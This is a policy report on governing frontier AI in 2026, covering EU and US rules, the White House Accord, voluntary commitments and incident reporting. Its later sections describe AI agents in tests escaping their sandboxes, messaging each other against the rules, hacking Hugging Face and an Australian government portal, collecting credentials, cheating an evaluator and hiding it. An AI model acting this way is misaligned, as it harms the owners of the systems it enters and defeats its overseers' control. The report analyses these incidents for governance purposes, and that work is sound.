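Models that a company uses only internally are harder to regulate, because the AI Act applies once a developer puts a model on the EU market. A company could use a very capable model for a year to write its software and do its research without selling it in the EU, and in that time the model could still escape its test environment or be stolen. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were in an internal test. If the company later sells the model in the EU, the code of practice requires it to account for risks from earlier stages of development, but by then the risk may have passed or already caused harm. California deals with this better by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

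Downloadable weights also limit what the law can do. The AI Act exempts openly licensed models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. The Commission could order the developer of a dangerous open model to withdraw it, and platforms would probably remove their copies, but the order would not affect copies that people had already downloaded. If the developer was a Chinese laboratory with no office, customers or bank account in Europe, the Commission might also be unable to collect a fine. The Commission therefore has the most power over an open model before its release, but that is also when it is least likely to know what a foreign laboratory is about to publish.

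### Taking companies at their word

In November 2026, research and campaign organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders about the AI Act. According to Uuk, they objected that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. This is probably the Act's greatest weakness. The signatories wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about matters such as computing power and test results, and to use evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed.

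Developers have a motive to judge their own models favorably. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen told the press that some companies were under competitive pressure and that there was clearly a danger they would release products without enough testing. A company's assessment can be too favorable even if it accurately describes everything the company did, for example if a test used too small a computing budget or the company left out the test most likely to give bad news.

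The Commission has replied that it does not intend to rely on developers' information alone. It is building its own secure test environments and is in contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Virkkunen said in July that the EU would pay for more evaluation capacity, especially in cybersecurity, and aimed to have it working by 2027. The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers inside the companies.

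There are also good reasons to leave the first assessment to developers. They know their models best, and they can fix a problem during training, before an official could see it. If the AI Office tested and approved every model, a company might think safety was the Office's job, and the Office would be reluctant to admit later that it had approved a bad model. The critics mostly accept this. They want someone to check the companies' work, which the Act already allows, so their complaint is more about whether there is enough money, staff and will to do the checks than about the law.

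The AI Office could check a developer's test results by rerunning only some of them. Suppose a developer reports 20 results and one is false. If officials rerun four at random, they have a 20% chance of including the false one. With a possible fine of €600 million, the expected fine for that lie is up to €120 million, which is a strong deterrent for a few weeks' work by a small team. Random checks are much worse at finding tests a company never ran. To find those, the Office needs its own list of tests that every developer of an advanced model should have done, and staff who know enough to notice when one is missing.

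## Relying on voluntary commitments

The European Commission has the legal power to check what a developer tells it. The US government has no such power over frontier models, so it relies mainly on public promises that companies can later drop. Britain, Japan and Singapore also rely more on requests than on legal requirements.

### Why governments settle for promises

Governments can get a promise from companies much faster than they can pass a law. Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, and by the end of the month six companies had signed an accord at the White House. The EU first proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and took more than five years to start enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. Promises are also easier to revise. If a test stops being useful, companies can agree on a better one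 at their next meeting, while a legislature might need a year to amend a statute that named the old test.

Some leaders also fear that binding rules would slow their companies and let a rival country get ahead. President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown, saying "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Business Standard. A leader who thinks this way may prefer a commitment that companies could abandon if a Chinese developer caught up.

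Governments often lack the votes to pass a law. On 29 September, the day companies signed the accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his AI safety bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if one senator objects. Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Everett and Gold (2026) reported that morning in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks between the parties on a joint bill had also stalled. A president can meet with chief executives and seek voluntary commitments without a vote in Congress.

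### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has one page of text and one page of signatures. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it alongside Trump. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop models, did not. The companies promised four "layers of controls and audits" but set no dates until they met officials on 3 December.

| Layer | What each company promises | Date |
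|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
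| Independent board committee | Oversee the work and receive the reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The wording on the boards is even weaker. Companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

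The officials at that meeting belong to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), so the report is due around the start of February 2027. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted that in early October the task force had no assigned role in enforcing the Accord. It has since at least obtained deadlines, so officials can check in January who has missed them.

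Clayton, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has pointed to finance as an example to follow because its regulators worked out risk models with the industry. But those regulators could punish a bank that ignored the models. The Accord has no penalty and no procedure for deciding whether a company has complied. Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

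A company that lied about complying might face more legal risk than one that did nothing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue businesses that deceive consumers, and its chairman sits on the task force. California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk might also apply. A company that announced it was leaving the Accord would probably break no law.

### Who picks the auditor and who reads the report

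Under the Accord, each company picks and pays its own auditor. Business Standard notes that the Accord doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing. The six companies are to meet regularly and agree on standards themselves. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and the Accord doesn't oblige the company to publish the report or send it to the government.

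Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord never defines who is qualified to do the assessments, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. In her example, a firm that helped design a developer's controls is later hired to judge them. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from stricter qualifications, but the danger she describes is familiar from accounting. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and barred those auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

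Under the Accord as it stands, a developer could hire the firm that built its monitoring software, ask only whether the software was running, and show the answer to three directors. The developer would have kept its promise about auditing, but nobody would know whether the software would catch a model breaking into a hospital's computer systems.

Roll Call describes a federal bill that would close most of these gaps. Large developers would have to hire a verifier licensed through the Commerce Department centre that tests models. The verifier would check them twice a year and send the results to the centre, and developers could owe up to $1 million a day for violations. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that NetChoice, a technology industry group, has complained that mandatory audits in the bipartisan House bill would put trade secrets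 at risk. This worry is fair if one verifier works for several rivals, but financial auditors have the same problem and manage it with confidentiality rules.

U.S. states may supply part of the missing standard. Crowell & Moring reports that new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors and that Illinois requires safety audits.

### What became of earlier promises

President Biden obtained a set of voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023, and sixteen companies had joined by the following summer. In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Rishi Bommasani and two co-authors used a detailed scoring scheme to grade each company's public disclosures against the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. On securing model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

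The researchers could score only public information, so a zero here may mean that a company has poor security or that it has good security but has not disclosed it. Either way, a government relying on the promise cannot tell which companies have kept it.

The commitments that companies made in Seoul in May 2024 were more specific. The signatories, eventually 20 companies, each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that point. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. One of them, xAI, published a draft by the deadline and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six months to publish it.

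The companies' published frameworks also leave much out. The campaign group SaferAI graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The companies generally did not quantify how much risk they would tolerate or specify which model capabilities would make them pause. The criteria are strict for such a young industry, and the study graded documents rather than conduct, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. But a vague framework is still a weak commitment, because it is hard to break.

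No one had the authority to decide whether a company had broken the Seoul commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the commitments, which Google denied. The commitments set no exact deadline for publishing test results.

Under its Hiroshima process, the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework in which organisations answer a common questionnaire about how they manage risk. The OECD's first analysis covered 20 organisations. Anyone can read and compare the answers, which helps companies that want to learn from others. But the OECD does not check whether the answers are true, and organisations that don't report face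 no penalty. The 20 organisations have shown that they are willing to report, but nobody has established how many of them follow the code.

### Britain, Japan and Singapore

Britain's government promised in July 2024 to put legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models. It had not published a bill by the end of 2025, and its AI Security Institute still tests models by agreement with their developers. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since called for a global pact on keeping humans in control of AI, but such a pact would not by itself give the institute any rights over developers in Britain.

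Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that asks companies to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate harmful cases and give guidance, but it imposes no fines. Singapore has published several voluntary frameworks, including one for AI agents in January 2026, and offers companies a testing toolkit called AI Verify. Nonbinding guidance can work well where companies expect to deal with the same officials for decades, but it is less likely to influence a developer in California with few staff in either country.

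### Whether promises prepare the way for law

Supporters of voluntary steps often say that they prepare the way for laws, because companies hire safety staff and find out which checks are useful, and lawmakers can then require what already works. The Seoul frameworks are the best evidence for this. California made such a framework compulsory for large developers in September 2025, 16 months after the summit, and New York followed. The EU's code of practice also calls for one.

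The record in Washington is much weaker. Three years after companies made their promises to Biden, Congress had passed no law on frontier models. The Accord says only that making its steps legally binding might be sensible later, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). It names no date or event that would start the process.

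Promises can also take the pressure off legislators. The Accord probably did not stop the Senate's talks, despite the suspicious timing in September, because they had stalled before anyone signed it. Campaigners had worried beforehand that promises would replace legislation. Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organisations wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September that voluntary transparency would fall short without binding federal standards (ARI, 2026). They wanted the government to set those standards and require independent audits.

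Amodei now argues for legislation too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, links five principles for a law to the steps in the Accord. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* gives the details:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of models they use internally as well as those they sell.
- Government agencies or authorised outsiders would test models and could block one that posed an unacceptable risk.
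- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- Regulators could stop the training or release of a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. The company presumably thinks a longer wait is right, since it wants Congress to impose one on everyone, but it has an obvious reason not to wait three months while its rivals continue. Voluntary commitments will tend to be weaker than companies think they should be whenever caution would make a company lose its lead.

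Voluntary commitments are also hard to check. Anthropic says it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original date or will see the day training starts. Tech Trenches still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing also mentions one, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

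AI companies have found it difficult to fully keep their promise to admit outside evaluators. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic and OpenAI with letting evaluators in, but says they have not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect intellectual property. He also suspects that a determined company could game compulsory risk reports without much difficulty. A statute would need to define access and give someone the power to reject a bad report.

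### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. Trump's adviser David Sacks calls Amodei's November plan an obvious case. He says its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that ordinary businesses use, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

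Suppose an audit costs $10 million a year, whatever the size of the company. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would pay 0.05% of its revenue, while a start-up with $20 million would pay half and probably close. If the requirement starts at $500 million in revenue, the threshold for the heaviest duties in California and New York, the smallest company covered would pay 2% and the start-up would pay nothing.

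Lawmakers can therefore answer much of this objection by exempting companies below a threshold. The main House bill ties its audits to a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Such exemptions leave some extra risk from the exempt companies' models.

Sacks also predicts delay. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), in August he compared a proposed testing body to a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and said that aviation and drug regulators take years to approve a product. "China's gonna win if we do this," he said. He has a point about aviation, since the FAA took about five years to approve the 737 MAX and a frontier model is obsolete long before that. This is a good argument for fixed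 deadlines and several licensed testers instead of one government queue, but a much weaker one against a 60-day wait.

David Sacks also argues that companies worried about the speed of AI development can slow down without the US government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to those that don't, and companies that agree to slow down together risk antitrust suits. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already filed such suits over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI.

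The Accord seems more open to capture than most of the bills. Six large companies will write the standards for their own auditors, without smaller competitors. A federal agency writing binding rules would normally have to publish a draft and respond to comments from anyone who objected, including Sacks's start-ups.

### Congress since the November elections

WLRN describes several of the federal proposals. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), and *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (PYMNTS, 2026) cover others.

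| Proposal in 2026 | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Require incident reports and outside audits; let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require developers to be able to shut their systems down |
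| AI Risk Management and Security Act, September | Mark Warner, Brian Schatz, Andy Kim (Democrats) | Create a safety board and daily penalties |
| Senate draft under negotiation, September | Senate negotiators | Impose a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws |
| Disclosure measure, September | A group of senators | Have the FTC enforce disclosure by certain AI companies |

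None of them had become law by early December. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The original would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal rules. That should please Democrats and Amodei, who wants any federal law to set a minimum standard, but it removes a reason for Republicans to vote for the bill.

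Trahan will need some Republican votes. From January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) adds that the administration has opposed binding safety mandates and that Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing and liability. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

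Public opinion may move a few of those votes. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, which already has more than two dozen members. Limits on selling advanced chips to China are closer to passing than any safety rule, because House leaders from both parties want them in the annual defence bill.

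Democratic committee leaders in the House have also asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Compliance is voluntary for now, but once Democrats take over the committees in January, they will be able to subpoena a company that refuses.

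## Responding to incidents that cross borders

House Democrats' 48-hour deadline would start when a company detects an incident, which may be long after the damage is done. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, on 11 July 2026. OpenAI did not notice anything wrong until 19 July. Both companies are American, but developers worldwide use Hugging Face, and OpenAI's agents also got into other systems, including an Australian government website. Officials in several countries had to work out what had happened and what, if anything, they could do about it.

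### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and tried to keep the agents from reaching the internet or each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions. Some inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke in to look for them. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

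The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some internal data, including four private code repositories. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports that the only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently connected with hacking tests. The agents gained nothing in the test by doing this. Most of the agents already had the right answer and kept going because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade it.

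| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents' message board; they let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI blocks the routes it has found and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible |
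| 19–21 July | OpenAI investigates an alert, finds the connection and goes public |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three organisations' systems |
| 10 September | OpenAI tells Australia about the government website |
| 21 September | The UN's scientific panel publishes its brief on the case |
| 6 November | The European Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents |

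### Detecting it

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intruders, when its monitoring software, which uses AI to pick out suspicious signals, flagged the break-in. Staff had removed the agents by the time the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They also used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

OpenAI was much better placed to see the attack coming, because it could read what its agents wrote, but its technical report describes warnings it missed. The team that saw the message board in May did not convey its significance to the people who handled security incidents. In June the on-call staff knew about the board and advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The alert on 19 July was also partly luck, because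 staff discovered the connection with Hugging Face while investigating the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own network.

OpenAI also says that the monitoring it uses on its products would have classified the behaviour as unsafe. A hacking test can run with the filters off and still have monitoring that alerts a person. Britain's AI Security Institute made a similar mistake the same month.

California law requires large developers to plan for the risk that a model they use internally will get around human oversight, but it lets them decide what monitoring to do. Governments could not see OpenAI's tests and could have noticed only the effects. Australia's security agencies missed the intrusion until OpenAI reported it, and an inquiry there will examine why, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

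### Telling the people affected

Hugging Face reported the breach to law enforcement and the public. On 17 July OpenAI, concerned as a customer, asked whether the intruders had reached its data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, so the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. In a later update, OpenAI (2026) said its agents had also used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services during the incident, and promised to notify the owners of affected services.

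OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the European Commission on their incidents before disclosing them publicly, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Meta and Google have also disclosed incidents in which their agents got into outside systems, according to Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files*.

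Australia waited much longer to learn that an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal. The portal held aggregate statistics on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government says the agent did not access personal information. The intrusion happened in June according to Outlook India and on 18 July according to ABC News. OpenAI reported it on 10 September, at least 54 days later, in an email to a department's general address. Officials were not confident that they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and the way the company had reported the intrusion.

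Some of those 54 days may have passed before OpenAI itself knew. The general email address is harder to excuse, since Australia's cyber security agency runs a 24-hour hotline.

The EU's and California's AI laws would not have helped the Australians much. The laws require developers to report incidents to regulators, but not to the owners of the systems that a model has entered. Owners who aren't told won't know to change their passwords or check for other damage.

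### Stopping the agents

Hugging Face could close the flaws in its own systems, rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials, but only OpenAI could turn the agents off. OpenAI began stopping the tests soon after the 19 July alert. By 23 July it had shut down all work with that family of research models and locked away their weights, and on 25 July it stopped all training of the model responsible. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still running.

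This part of the response went fairly well, mainly because the company that could stop the agents also wanted to. A government probably could not have forced a reluctant company to act as quickly. The Commission's enforcement powers did not begin until August, and the main model had never been on the European market. Hugging Face could have asked a court for an injunction, but it would first have needed to know whom to name as the defendant.

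### Deciding who is responsible

In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the breach "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents" (Yildirim, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*). He is surely right, because an agent cannot pay damages or go to prison, and OpenAI's staff decided how to isolate the test and whether to continue it after the June alert.

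Establishing that responsibility in court would be harder. US hacking law mainly punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the break-in. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, with the June alert as its best evidence, but it has so far worked closely with OpenAI. Bessent, the treasury secretary, wants legal consequences for companies whose agents break out, but he cannot bring charges himself. Australia's inquiry will consider whether OpenAI could face legal consequences there.

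Anthropic's incidents also involve a contractor. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* explains that Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, misconfigured the tests and left Claude with real internet access. Claude then got into the three organisations' systems by simple means, such as guessing weak passwords. Irregular controlled the network, but Anthropic chose Irregular and trained the model. Each has an incentive to blame the other unless the law makes one of them answer to the victims first.

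The European Commission is the regulator most likely to test these questions. The Commission says its scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, which models were involved and which cases had affected Europe. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had filed reports but that her officials still lacked an overview and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

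KultureGeek reports that the replies arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

Any such case will depend partly on the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the Act does not apply during testing. The official argues that it does apply once a model leaves the test and affects the EU market, and says this happened at Hugging Face. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on sale. The Commission's position is easier to defend for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, than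 for the research model that did most of the damage. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could also argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly.

### Learning from it

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, alongside an independent report by two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research. This is far more than most companies publish after a breach. But according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, METR had agreed to a short review of specific questions and said it was not a full investigation of the causes. OpenAI also chose the reviewers. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company still had not disclosed everything.

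The United States has no AI equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, which has legal powers to obtain records when it investigates aviation accidents. Members of Congress have sent questions, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, and the companies that suffered a break-in can publish what they know. OpenAI announced a framework for tracking and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation, but the company will decide which cases qualify.

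The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. If agents at four companies had all begun leaving each other messages in May, each company might have treated the behaviour as an isolated oddity.

### What the UN panel made of it

The UN panel's September brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. According to the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, researchers had long expected people to lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its developers did not intend, was capable enough to act on that goal, and met nothing in its surroundings that stopped it. In his view, all three were present together outside a laboratory in July.

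The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) draws the immediate conclusion that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity while safeguards were falling behind, as the panel had warned in July. The panel's more serious worry is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Better isolation might then stop working once agents can understand it and plan around it. The panel makes no forecast, but it refuses to treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

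The July incident was a partial loss of control under the panel's definition, because OpenAI failed to direct or constrain its agents for more than a week but could stop them once it understood what they were doing.

OpenAI's own evidence supports much of the more serious interpretation. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents more often sent each other unauthorised messages and tried to probe the systems around them, and the training then rewarded some of this cheating. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Others stopped working on their own tasks to gain access and collect credentials for the group.

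Before the panel's brief, the security company Recorded Future had given a more ordinary explanation. It considered the breach a failure of control and governance more than a leap in ability. Human attackers have long used most of the same techniques. The test itself also encouraged persistence, and an agent that rarely gives up on a task it cannot finish will try stranger and stranger methods. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198.

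These explanations are compatible, and better isolation and monitoring would probably have prevented this breach under either. But they lead to different responses. If poor security was the whole problem, governments could treat AI testing like other dangerous laboratory work and require proper containment. If training produces agents that knowingly break rules, containment is only a temporary measure, and regulators should also ask how developers train their models. The July evidence is strong enough to justify that question, but too weak to support the forecast by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that losing control of powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. One contained incident is little evidence of when such a catastrophe might happen.

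### What counts as an incident

Each set of rules has its own definition of an incident and its own deadline for reporting one. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets the deadlines.

| Rules | Who reports to whom | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
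| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| OECD common reporting framework | Any government or organisation that adopts it | Harm from developing, using or malfunctioning AI; events that could plausibly lead to harm are "hazards" | None |

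From January 2027, New York will allow 72 hours to report an incident. In February 2025, the OECD published a framework for reporting AI incidents, separate from its questionnaire on how companies manage risk. The framework lists 29 pieces of information about an incident, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses it. It doesn't oblige anyone to report, but two countries that used it could compare their records.

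The Hugging Face breach fits the EU code's category for cybersecurity breaches reasonably well, but it is unclear whether it counts under California's law. Because nobody died or was hurt, it would count only if the agents deceived OpenAI to get past its controls. The law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to produce it. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that this exclusion applies because a hacking test is designed to produce hacking. The state could answer that OpenAI had asked its agents to attack the software in the test, not OpenAI's own controls, and that the UN panel found the agents had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Both arguments are serious, and a company under commercial pressure will tend to choose the one that lets it avoid reporting the breach.

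Definitions of an incident differ even more on smaller cases. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, describes OpenAI agents taking over a German programming site and posting more than 18,000 messages there. The monitor counts this as an incident, as it does the Hugging Face breach in OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). (AI writes these entries, and they do not represent the OECD's official views.) Under the EU's rules, someone would first have to decide whether losing control of a small website is "serious". The Australian portal held only statistics that have since become public, and few safety laws would count the intrusion as an incident. Albanese still expressed "extreme concern", because governments care about uninvited agents in their systems even when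 the agents take nothing of value.

*Illustration 5: when the clock starts.* If the clock started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with the breach, the five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July and the 15-day deadline on 4 August, by which time OpenAI had already told everyone. If it started with the alert on 27 June, the deadlines would have fallen on 2 July, nine days before the break-in, and 12 July, the second day of the break-in.

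A report in June would have been the most useful, but neither EU nor California law clearly required one, because the agents had not yet harmed anybody outside OpenAI. Pilots and airlines report near misses so that hazards can be fixed before they cause harm. AI laws could also require developers to report any agent that breaks the rules of its test by reaching the internet or another company's systems. Regulators would receive many trivial reports, but a short form with a monthly deadline would be enough for harmless incidents.

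### A line between Washington and Beijing

If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead, the company's engineers would have seen an attack coming from American servers. They would have had no way to tell whether it was a test gone wrong or an intelligence operation. Chinese officials might have retaliated before anyone at OpenAI knew there was a problem.

Bessent said in September that the United States hoped to communicate openly with China about AI incidents, perhaps through an "incident line", according to The Blaze's *Bessent blames Sam Altman for OpenAI's rogue tech* (2026). After a summit between the two countries that month, the US government announced an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents. The announcement did not specify what counts as an incident, who answers a message or how quickly.

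In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. For urgent messages, they would use the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which had opened in 1963. The side whose weapon was involved also had to make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. An equivalent agreement for AI would oblige a government to report the incident and to make the developer in its country stop the AI agents involved.

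Nuclear weapons were easier to cover with such a channel because governments owned them and knew where they were. On 11 July, Washington could not have warned Beijing about OpenAI's agents, since OpenAI did not know either. A government can pass on news only as fast as its companies report it, and no general federal law requires American developers to report AI incidents. The channel may therefore be more useful for questions than for warnings. If a Chinese victim found an American server's name in its records, as Hugging Face did, Beijing could ask Washington about it the same day, and US officials could call the developer.

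When one government calls another about an incident, someone also has to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A duty officer with standing orders to answer would be more dependable than a minister who has to weigh how answering will look.

Both governments also have reasons to keep quiet. Reporting that an unreleased model has escaped reveals roughly how capable it is, and the other side may not believe that the attack was an accident. The first agreement should probably cover only cases in which silence is plainly more dangerous than reporting, such as AI agents inside the other country's power grid, hospitals or military networks.

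President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, although Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. None of these statements specified what the incident channel covers, who answers it or how fast.

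## Dividing the work between states and international bodies

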